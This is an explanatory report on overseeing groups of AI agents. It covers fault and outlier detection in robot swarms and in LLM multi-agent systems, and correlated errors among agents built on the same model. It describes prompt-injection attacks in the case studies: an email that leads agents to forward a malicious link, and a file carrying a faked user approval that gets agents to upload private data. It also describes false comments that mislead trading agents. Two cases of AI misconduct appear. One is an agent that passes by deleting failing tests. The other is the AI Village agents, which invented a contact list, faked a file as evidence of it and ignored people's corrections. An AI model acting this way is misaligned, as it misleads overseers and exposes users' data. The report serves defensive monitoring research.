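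This advice is nearly the opposite of neglect benevolence, and it is plausible for a group that is spreading a false belief. But the experiment varied the size of the group, not the timing of the correction, and the agents with clearer pieces had them from the start. A group of eight that has been talking for an hour might be harder to correct than a group of 128 that has just begun.

The type of intervention matters too. The robots' operator changed the goal, while Pavlova and Tanaka kept the goal the same and supplied better evidence. Suppose a team of agents is preparing a report on France and the client now wants one on Peru. Letting them finish the old report would waste most of their work, even if they were about to agree on every detail. But if they are about to resolve a disagreement about the client's sales figures, a supervisor who rules early without seeing the evidence could replace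 a correct answer with a wrong one.

### The ordinary cost of interrupting

An agent may also do better without interruptions because stopping and restarting takes effort. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* reports that people may need up to seven seconds to resume a task after an interruption. An AI agent that stops halfway through a job may likewise have to reread files or repeat a test before continuing.

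The delay caused by an interruption is different from neglect benevolence. If an interruption makes a 10-minute job take 11 minutes, the extra minute may be the same whether the interruption came early or late. Neglect benevolence occurs only when the group's state improves while it is left alone, so that the same command has a better effect later. The remedies also differ. Better notes would help an agent restart faster, but they would not help a group of agents that had not yet finished comparing their evidence.

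A supervisor can avoid much of the usual disruption by saving questions and comments for a natural break, such as the end of a task. Waiting makes sense even if the agents never settle. It makes less sense when an agent is building on a mistake, because every further step may add to what needs fixing.

### What an experiment on agents would need

To find out whether groups of AI agents show neglect benevolence, researchers would have to give the same groups the same intervention at different times. Pavlova and Tanaka did not vary the time of their corrections. Yan and colleagues let the time of a takeover vary, but their simulation had only one AI. They leave groups of agents and delays in noticing incidents to future work.

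The Flag Game would be a good place to start, because the researchers know the right answer and can replay a game with the same evidence and the same order of conversations. They could replace one agent's piece of flag before the first exchange, or after one, two, four or eight exchanges per agent. A useful experiment would vary four other things:

- **Messages.** Some groups would exchange messages and others would work separately. If waiting helps only the groups that talk, the benefit probably comes from agents adjusting to one another.
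- **Pauses.** Some groups would stop and restart without receiving anything new. Any loss in these groups is the ordinary cost of an interruption.
- **Type of intervention.** Some groups would get better evidence, some a new goal, and some a wrong instruction from a mistaken supervisor.
- **Group size.** This would separate the effect of a late correction from the effect of a large group.

The main measurements would be how often the final answer is right, how long the group takes and how much computing it uses. Researchers should also record how much the agents agreed just before the intervention, and whether they were right, to distinguish groups that had settled on a wrong answer from those that had settled on a right one.

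If groups of agents behave like the robots, intervening after some delay should give better results than intervening earlier or later. If mistakes mainly build on one another, the earliest correction should work best. The researchers would need about 150 games for each intervention time to reliably tell a success rate of 60% from one of 75%. That would have been a lot to ask of the 21 people who steered the robots, but a program can run the games and deliver the corrections. People would need to take part later, to test whether they can recognise the right moment to intervene and whether they still tend to step in too soon.

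## Outlier detection in a swarm of 20 robots

A supervisor can more safely leave a group alone if something raises an alert when a member fails. Outlier detection finds faulty members by looking for behaviour that differs from the rest of the group. It suits robot swarms because the robots can compare behaviour themselves, and nobody has to describe correct behaviour in advance. But it depends on healthy members behaving alike and on faults being rare, and a group of AI agents may not meet either condition.

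### Why swarms need fault detection

Researchers often assumed that swarms were robust because the other robots could cover for a few that failed. Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that people asserted this more often than they tested it. According to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), they found that swarms do gain robustness from many simple robots working in parallel without central control. But they also found that a swarm can't always tolerate partly failed robots, which go on influencing their neighbours.

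Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately caused failures in a swarm whose task depended on the robots' interactions. With the worst kind of partial failure, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as its size increased. A simplified calculation suggests this is because a larger swarm is more likely to contain a faulty robot. If each robot has a 1% chance per hour of developing such a fault, and one faulty robot is enough to hold up the swarm, the chance of a hold-up within an hour is about 10% with 10 robots and 63% with 100. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, notes that adding robots cannot solve such problems.

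The harm a faulty robot does depends on the task. In the simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), robots collected resources and brought them to a base. In open space, a motor failure could cripple one robot and have little effect on the others. In narrow corridors, a stuck robot could block the way, but robots that broke down outside the corridors sometimes helped the rest by reducing traffic.

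*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes testing whether failed robots do more harm than good by comparing a swarm that contains them with a smaller swarm of only the working robots. If the smaller swarm does better, finding and removing the failed robots would help.

Robots can also do harm by passing on false information. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) describes a rescue swarm in which a robot lights a beacon when it finds a survivor, and the others relay the signal. The swarm can easily tolerate one robot that cannot move, but a robot that lights its beacon by mistake can send the others to the wrong place.

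### How the robots judge one another

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, simulated 20 small wheeled robots in an arena 3 metres square. Each robot could estimate the distance and direction of others within a metre. The robots looked for faults in a repeating 10-second cycle:

1. **Observe.** Each robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour it can sense. Has the neighbour had another robot within 15 centimetres for most of the last 10 seconds? Has it had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away? Has it moved more than 15% of the distance it could have covered? The other three ask whether it turns while moving more than 5% of the time: overall, with other robots nearby, and with none nearby.
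2. **Compare notes.** Robots share their answers and take the majority view on each question. The result is a pattern of six ones and zeros, such as 101110. There are 64 possible patterns.
3. **Classify.** Each robot runs a small simulation of an immune system, in which one kind of cell attacks a pattern and another kind restrains the attack. When many robots show a pattern, the restraining cells win and the robot treats it as normal. When few do, the attacking cells win and the robot treats it as abnormal.
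4. **Vote.** After nine seconds, each robot decides whether a neighbour's behaviour was abnormal most of the time. The robots spend the last second voting. A robot that receives more than five votes about a neighbour accepts the majority verdict and passes it on.

This process includes no description of a broken motor or sensor. If the whole swarm changes what it is doing, the common patterns and the standard for normal behaviour change with it.

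For the three questions about turning, the observers rely partly on the neighbour itself, which measures how sharply its wheels are turning it and sends out the figure. They combine this figure with the distance they have seen the neighbour travel. A robot whose wheels are slipping may report a turn, but the observers will not count the turn if they can see that the robot is stuck.

### Detection rates, delays and false alarms

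Tarapore and colleagues tested seven faults, one robot at a time. They tested each fault in 20 ten-minute runs with each of five group behaviours: gathering, spreading out, flocking, moving to a beacon and foraging. The table gives the average share of time that the swarm's vote identified the faulty robot.

| Fault | Four simpler behaviours | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right or both motors stopped; obstacle sensors stuck at their highest reading or giving random readings | 89% | 84%* |
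| Obstacle sensors stuck at their lowest reading | 55% | 84%* |
| Sensor for locating other robots gives wrong readings | 32% | 1% |

*One average for all six types of fault in these two rows.

The low scores varied widely between runs, mostly because the faults did not always change what the robot did. Robots that were spreading out did not use the sensor for locating other robots, so breaking it made no difference. Foraging robots did not use this sensor while exploring or returning to the nest, which took up 92% of their time. The fault would matter only later, when a robot had to follow a signal to a new resource.

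Healthy neighbours could also hide a fault. When a robot that couldn't sense obstacles joined a flock, the others moved out of its way and the flock carried on normally. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that each robot might detect such faults by comparing its own measurements with what its neighbours observe.

The researchers reported detection delays only for a side experiment, and not by type of fault. Detection took 51 seconds on average when the robots' clocks agreed and 127 seconds when they were several seconds apart. Judging behaviour over a shorter period would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

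In swarms with no faulty robots, the vote wrongly flagged a robot 1% to 3% of the time, depending on the group's behaviour. The rate was higher in two flocking runs, where between one and five robots happened to start far from the others. They wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before finding the flock, which the rest had joined within 30 seconds, and the swarm flagged them although they were working normally.

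The detector raised few false alarms when the swarm's behaviour changed. When all the robots gradually switched from one behaviour to another and back, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 1%. When Tarapore and colleagues removed the resource that foraging robots were collecting, the rate rose to about 3% while the robots adjusted.

Foraging robots also had different roles at any moment. They spent 64% of their time exploring, 28% returning to the nest, 6% signalling and 2% collecting, yet false alarms averaged only 2%. Outlier detection can therefore handle some variety. It probably helped that every robot ran the same program and could take on any role, and that the six questions were broad enough to allow small differences.

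These experiments were all simulations, but *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) describes a similar detector, also based on immune responses and voting, that accurately identified a faulty robot in swarms of real robots.

### XG-Guard and SentinelAgent

XG-Guard applies outlier detection to AI agents that discuss a question with one another. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it to find agents that an attacker has taken over:

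1. A small language model converts each agent's response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for each word or part of a word.
2. XG-Guard adds some information about the agents whose messages each agent receives.
3. It averages the numbers across all the agents to represent the theme of the conversation.
4. It scores each agent by its distance from that average, using both the whole response and the individual words.
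5. It cuts off the three agents with the highest scores from the rest.

Pan and colleagues trained XG-Guard only on conversations without attacks, then tested it on three kinds of attack: harmful instructions, misuse of tools (for example, to steal personal data), and false entries in an agent's memory. The agents were connected in four layouts, and the ranges below cover all four. "Correct ranking" is the chance that an attacked agent gets a higher score than a healthy one, which would be 50% with random scores. The last two columns show the share of agents whose behaviour was malicious or incorrect after three rounds of conversation.

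| Attack and task | Correct ranking | Bad behaviour, no defence | Bad behaviour, XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, common-sense questions | 87–91% | 33–47% | 21–25% |
| Instructions, exam questions | 92–95% | 28–45% | 18–22% |
| Instructions, school mathematics | 97–99% | 14–19% | 9–12% |
| Tools | 99–100% | 32–48% | 5–9% |
| Memory, false documents | 99–100% | 18–27% | 2–6% |
| Memory, common-sense questions | 91–96% | 21–28% | 1–4% |

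These results are strong compared with those of the best earlier method that did not need labelled examples of attacks, which ranked agents correctly 56% to 94% of the time. Some of the remaining bad behaviour was probably ordinary error, because the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On the common-sense questions in the first row, a detector trained on labelled attacks ranked agents almost perfectly but still left 18% to 20% of them behaving badly.

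All the faults in these tests were deliberate attacks. An attacked agent may write something that stands out, and XG-Guard gave high scores to phrases such as "find the personal details". An agent that misreads a date or uses an outdated price may write like the other agents. XG-Guard measures how unusual a response is, so these tests are weak evidence of how well it would catch honest mistakes.

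Always flagging three agents also suits an experiment better than everyday use, because it would cut off three healthy agents in a group where none had been attacked.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a network of agents and tools connected by messages and tool calls. It uses ordinary rules and language models to check each agent, each message and each path through the network. Checking paths matters because several steps can each look harmless but do damage together.

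One of the two case studies involved an email assistant. An incoming email contained a request for a reply and an instruction to forward the email to another address. One agent classified the email as routine, and another forwarded it, including a link to a malicious website. Every agent was doing roughly the job it had been given. In the other case study, a text file contained a false claim that it could only be read by running it as a program, along with an invented conversation in which the user appeared to approve this. The agents ran the program, which uploaded a private file to an outside server.

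SentinelAgent detected both attacks, but He and colleagues do not report how often it would catch attacks or raise false alarms in a larger set of cases. It compares agents with their stated roles and with security rules that people have reviewed, without relying on what the other agents are doing, so it isn't purely an outlier detector.

### When healthy agents have different jobs

The agents in XG-Guard's tests all discussed the same question, so an average response made sense. Suppose instead that 19 agents each translate one page of a website and the twentieth updates a software library that 200 files use. The twentieth agent will look very unusual even if its work is perfect, much as the swarm mistakenly flagged robots that joined the flock late. A translator that leaves out an important warning will look normal, because it has changed one page like the others.

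He et al. considered treating every path outside the expected ones as a possible attack, but found this would cause too many false alarms. Instead, they asked a language model to suggest specific kinds of abnormal behaviour for each system, and security experts then reviewed the list.

Comparing agents only with others that do the same job would help if there were enough of them. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2025) tested a detector that compares robots' speed, turning and power use. For motor faults, the detector needed about five robots to keep false alarms low. The number could be different for AI agents, but a team with one programmer, one tester and one writer has no two agents that can be compared this way.

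### When most of the agents share a fault

Outlier detection assumes that most agents are healthy. Suppose a faulty instruction makes 15 of 20 agents record prices without tax, while the other five include it. If each faulty agent has a value of 1 and each healthy agent a value of 0, the group's average is 0.75. The faulty agents are 0.25 away from that average and the healthy ones are 0.75 away, so the detector flags the five healthy agents.

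Acting on these alerts would make the group worse. If the system cuts off the three most unusual agents, as XG-Guard does, it removes three healthy ones. The share of faulty agents then rises from 75% (15 of 20) to 88% (15 of 17). If all 20 agents had the fault, none would stand out and the system would raise no alert.

O'Keeffe tested this problem by letting up to ten robots wear out at once. With one to five wearing out, false alarms about motors were rare. With six or more, they became more common because healthy robots were now the unusual ones. The increase was mainly in versions of the detector that also stored a library of earlier faults. Worn robots also made one another look normal, which delayed their detection.

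In another experiment, O'Keeffe suddenly reduced the condition of some robots' motors by a third. When this happened to most of the swarm, the detector missed most of the affected robots. The stored library of known faults helped it catch more of them, because it could recognise a known fault even when the fault was common, but it still missed many.

This tolerance is sometimes useful. If rough ground slows every robot, the swarm should not report them all as broken. But a detector that only compares robots with one another cannot tell a shared fault from a shared change in conditions. The same problem arises with AI agents when someone changes their common instructions or replaces the model they run on. Agents on the same model may also make the same mistakes without any such change.

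### Why most alerts can be false

Rare faults make it easier to identify normal behaviour, but they also mean that most alerts may be wrong. Suppose 5 of 1,000 agents are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty agents but also flags 5% of healthy ones:

- True alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alerts: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75

The supervisor gets about 55 alerts, of which about 50 are false. If each takes four minutes to check, finding the five faulty agents takes more than three and a half hours. A supervisor may also start to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

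A flag was more likely to be right in the swarm of 20 because one robot in 20 was faulty. With a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the swarm would flag an average of 0.89 robots correctly and 0.38 wrongly at any moment, so about 70% of its flags would be right.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first and the supervisor applies it only to the 55 flagged agents, about seven alerts would remain, and four or five of them would be true. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both flag agents because their tasks are unusual, the second check would remove few of the false alerts.

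XG-Guard's ranking scores do not measure how many false alerts a supervisor would get. A detector that usually ranks attacked agents above healthy ones can still flag many healthy agents if its threshold is too low. Designers would need to know the false-alarm rate at their planned threshold, measured on the kinds of work their agents do.

### Other ways to judge an agent

A detector can compare an agent with a standard that stays the same when most of the group goes wrong, rather than with the agent's neighbours.

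| Standard | Works if agents have different jobs? | Works if most agents share a fault? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Only with enough similar agents | No | Treats unusual work as faulty |
| The agent's own task specification | Yes | Yes, if the specification is right | Misses anything the specification leaves out |
| Past runs | Yes, if earlier runs included similar work | Yes, if the earlier runs were healthy | Unreliable for new kinds of work |
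| An outside check, such as a test suite | Yes | Yes | Covers only what the tests measure |

Robots can check each other against something like a specification. In an approach Millard helped develop, a robot simulates how a neighbour should behave and compares the simulation with what the neighbour does. Khalastchi and Kalech explain that this is hard in a large swarm because each robot reacts to its neighbours and may change its behaviour many times a second. The observer therefore needs a lot of up-to-date information to predict what a robot should do next.

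A specification may be easier to use with AI agents, because they usually need instructions anyway. A translation agent's instructions might be to translate 12 pages, keep every link and change no code. Ordinary software can check the links and the list of changed files without any information about what other agents have done. It cannot easily check whether the translation is accurate. A mistake in the specification will also affect every agent that follows it.

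Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, use past runs as the standard. Before an agent receives a message, their system simulates how it might affect that agent and the rest of the group. A model trained on healthy runs then tries to reconstruct the simulated result. A large error suggests that the message would push the group into an unfamiliar state. SAIGuard sets its threshold like this:

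threshold = median error + *k* × 1.4826 × typical deviation

The median error comes from healthy runs, and the typical deviation is the median distance between those runs' errors and that median. A higher *k* means fewer alerts. If the median error is 10, the typical deviation is 1 and *k* is 3, the system flags errors above about 14.4. It then blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it. If the alarm is false, this does less harm than cutting off a healthy agent.

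In a pilot test with six agents, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent through its tools and compared the result with a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the group's combined state changed by 51.78%. A detector that checked agents one at a time might have missed the attack. The gap may be partly due to how they measured it, since a small change can be a large percentage if the agents' normal states partly cancel out when combined. Khalastchi and Kalech also note that watching a group as a whole can reveal that something is wrong without identifying which member caused it.

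A test suite that checks whether prices include tax would fail the 15 faulty agents in the example and pass the other five, regardless of which group is larger. But somebody has to think of the test first, and many tasks, such as writing a market report, have no complete set of tests.

Outside checks can also improve a detector that compares members with one another. O'Keeffe assumed that maintenance would reveal what was wrong with a robot, and used this to label the faults in the detector's library. In 87% of cases where the detector later found a real motor fault that matched an entry in the library, it correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out. A supervisor could record what turned out to be wrong with each flagged agent, so that software can recognise the same fault even after it has become common.

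Outlier detection is still useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose 100 agents make the same update to different programs, and one passes its tests by deleting those that failed. That agent stands out if the other 99 deleted none. If most of the agents had deleted tests, comparing them would not reveal the problem, but checking each one against a written rule that forbids deleting tests would.

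## Agents built on the same model, and errors that spread between agents

AI agents can develop the same fault in two ways. In a common-cause failure, many agents make the same mistake because they have the same model, instructions or tools. In a spreading failure, one agent makes a mistake and passes it to others through messages, shared files or results.

Shared weaknesses and spreading errors need different remedies. Agents with the same weakness will fail together even if they never communicate, so cutting the links between them won't help. Errors spread only through those links, but they can pass between agents that run on different models.

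### A prediction market with one model

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the price shows how likely the group thinks that answer is. The price is most accurate when traders make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which all the traders are AI agents running on the same model.

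The agents were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The 50 questions came from a test about common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The agents started with $100 each and traded one after another, in random order, for three rounds. Each agent saw the current prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, it bought shares, spending more when the gap was larger. Agents carried their money over from one question to the next, so those that were right early had more influence later.

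The market of ten honest agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so it may not have been worse. Begin and colleagues also list the same 67.6% for a market with one dishonest trader among the ten, and two other sets of runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The safer conclusion is that ten agents did no better than one. Adding more agents didn't help either, since accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with five to 40 agents.

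The researchers ran single agents on four small models and noted which questions each run got wrong, to see how similar the mistakes were. A correlation of 1 would mean two runs failed on exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean their failures were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.679 between runs of the same model and 0.396 between runs of different models. The same-model figures ranged from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral.

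These agents worked separately, so they could not have copied one another. In the markets, where Llama agents could see prices that other agents had moved, correlations were about 0.60 to 0.70. Seeing the prices may have made the agents a little more alike, but most of the similarity was already there.

Part of the correlation comes from training. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns to give the preferred kind. Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3 models before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so skipping the step to get more varied agents could make them less accurate.

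### The effective number of independent agents

The effective number of independent agents is how many fully independent agents would carry as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then:

σ²/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

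If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and only σ²/*N* would remain. The term (*N* − 1)ρ appears because each agent's error is correlated with those of the *N* − 1 others. The average of *M* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten agents on the same model, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or 1.4.

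| Number of agents | Effective number, same model (ρ = 0.679) | Effective number, different models (ρ = 0.396) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher. Going from ten agents to a thousand therefore adds almost nothing.

The formula comes from survey sampling and assumes that all agents are equally prone to error and every pair is equally correlated. The last column of the table therefore applies only if every agent runs on a different model. With five agents on each of two models, the average correlation would be about 0.52, and the ten agents would count as 1.8 independent ones. The correlation also depends on the questions. A test about misconceptions may raise it, because models learn many of the same misconceptions from similar text.

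The formula applies only to agents that answer the same question. A thousand agents with different jobs still do a thousand jobs, whatever model they run on. But if the supervisor asks all of them whether a plan is safe, the supervisor may learn little more from the thousand answers than from one.

The correlation between pairs of agents' errors isn't enough to predict how often every agent will fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups with the same error rates and the same correlations between pairs can still differ in how often all their members fail together. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while an estimate from the correlations between all the pairs had predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on only 17 shared failures.

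### How different other companies' models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine larger models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, almost the same as between the small models in the prediction-market study, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, which suggests that people also share mistakes, but far fewer than the models do.

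Some questions are hard for every model, which makes errors correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent models for which the same questions were hard. This shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what nine independent voters would have achieved.

In the largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used three datasets: 349 models answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering about 14,000, and 20 models rating how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that two good models wouldn't look similar just because both are usually right.

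In the set with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the set with 349 models, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company were more alike, but unrelated models could also be very similar. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

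### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Most of this evidence suggests that more accurate models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in all three of their data sets, even after accounting for pairs of models made by the same company. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in how models trade shares.

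In one study, researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, along with recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each trade that the gap explained, then compared the remainder between pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide. The remainder could also include sensible reactions to the other information, so similar behaviour was not necessarily a similar mistake.

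*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception in which the two best models in its test, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This is a single pair, but it shows that two strong models can fail on different questions.

Better models also make fewer mistakes, which can matter more than how similar the mistakes are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If both have an error rate of *p*, it becomes:

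shared error rate = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two older models are each wrong 30% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both are wrong 17.4% of the time. Two newer models are each wrong only 10% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both are wrong 6.4% of the time, so the newer pair is much safer overall. But when one older model is wrong, the other is right 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the newer models. A supervisor who relies on disagreement to find mistakes would therefore miss a larger share of the newer models' mistakes.

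### When every agent reads the same false news

Similar behaviour can be useful when the agents have good information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share, with traders that bought and sold at random and AI agents that all ran on one model. They ran the simulation separately for each of two Claude models and for Gemini. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were AI agents.

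The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of the agents' orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones.

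This was a common-cause failure caused by shared information. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed a bad instruction. Since each market used only one AI model, the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have done better. A mixture might not have helped much if all the models had believed the comments.

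### One wrong number and three agents that accept it

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example of a spreading failure at a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Three other agents then accept the number:

1. The procurement agent places rush orders for enough material to make 105,000 units.
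2. The production agent sees the forecast and the confirmed orders. It reorganises the factory and books overtime.
3. The logistics agent sees the planned production and reserves trucks and warehouses.

The production agent has two documents that agree, but both depend on the same misread chart. By the end, a supervisor would find a forecast, purchase orders, a factory schedule and truck bookings that all fit together. They fit because each agent used the number it was given, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

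Suppose each of the three agents has a 20% chance of noticing the error. If those chances are independent, the error gets past all three 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the agents run on the same model and always notice or miss the same things, it gets past them 80% of the time. A shared weakness can therefore make an error more likely to spread.

In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases when one agent passes an answer to another: the second agent may repeat an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. They trained a program to estimate, after a run is over, how likely each agent is to be wrong. For each message, the program learns how a correct sender and a mistaken sender would each affect the receiver's risk of error, and weights the two effects by the chance that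 the sender was wrong.

For example, suppose a receiver starts with a 50% risk of error. Its log-odds of error (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being wrong to its chance of being right) are then 0. Using the message lowers the log-odds by 1 if the sender is right and raises them by 2 if the sender is wrong. If the sender has a 60% risk of error, the weighted average change is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, which raises the receiver's risk to 69%. The program then uses that 69% to calculate the risk for the next agent in the chain.

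Ganguly and colleagues tested this on groups of four agents running on small Qwen3 models. In chains, where each agent saw only the previous agent's answer, the program gave a wrong final answer a higher risk score than a right one 66% of the time. When it didn't carry the risk along the chain, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores could help a supervisor choose which results to check first, but they're too weak to justify leaving any result unchecked. The program also works only after the agents have finished, when the trucks may already be booked.

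### Why a mixture of models may not stop an error

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event together in a public experiment called the AI Village. One, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent, a Claude model, created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

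Running on different models did not protect the agents, because the error spread through a shared file. Reading such an error can mislead even a model that would normally get the answer right. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that an error earlier in the conversation could lead even initially confident models into mistakes.

The framework includes checks at the points where work passes between agents. In the manufacturer's case, the forecasting agent could fill in a form with a field for the number of units, and software could reject any value far outside the usual range. The form alone would not help, since 105,000 is a valid number. In the AI Village, labels showing where each file came from would have let an agent see that another agent had just created the list. Saved copies of earlier work let the supervisor undo what agents have built on a mistake. A final check against the user's original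 request can catch errors that each agent passed on in the proper form.

Who runs the agents determines which of these a supervisor can use. The framework distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems where several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. In the first, the supervisor can change any agent's model or add a check anywhere. In the other two, someone else controls part of the chain. A company may not know that its supplier's agent runs on the same model as its own, so it could treat agreement between the two agents as independent confirmation when both have missed the same error.

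### Agreement as evidence

Agents can also agree because they have persuaded one another of a wrong answer, as some groups did in the Flag Game. But answers given separately can also be unanimous and wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model a set of medical questions, each eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

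Agreement between different models can also mislead a supervisor. When all nine models in Kohli's study agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was about 0.77 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

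*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that more consistent answers were more often right. But the relationship was weak, and consistency was least useful as a sign of correctness for the frontier model whose answers were most consistent. A supervisor can use disagreement to decide what to check first, but shouldn't treat agreement as a reason to skip checking important work.

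One way to test a unanimous answer is to present evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had the system search for documents that contradicted its answer and then asked again. The system changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the challenge changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. About 61 answers would change, including 27 that had been wrong. Someone who checked only those 61 would find mistakes much faster than by checking at random, but would miss the 107 wrong answers that didn't change.

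### Choosing a reviewer

People often have one AI agent check another's work. If both run on the same model, the reviewer may accept the mistakes that most need catching. For a rough estimate of the problem using the formula for shared errors, suppose the agent and the reviewer each get 20% of questions wrong, and the reviewer accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

| Reviewer | Correlation of errors | Share of the agent's mistakes that the reviewer misses |
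|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.679 | 74% |
| Different model | 0.396 | 52% |
| Fully independent | 0 | 20% |

Real reviewers could do better, because spotting a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. They could also do worse if the first agent's answer persuades them. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers.

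The table suggests that a different model is worth using, but choosing one from a different company may add little further benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on whether claims were true, mostly by reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for two different models from the same family. Yet pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered more than its family, so a supervisor who picks a weaker reviewer for variety may gain nothing.

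Combining many models has similar limits. Kohli's panel of nine models got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8% alone. Chen found that combinations rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, and that the gains came from combining models that failed on different questions. A supervisor can look for such models by testing candidates on past work with known answers.

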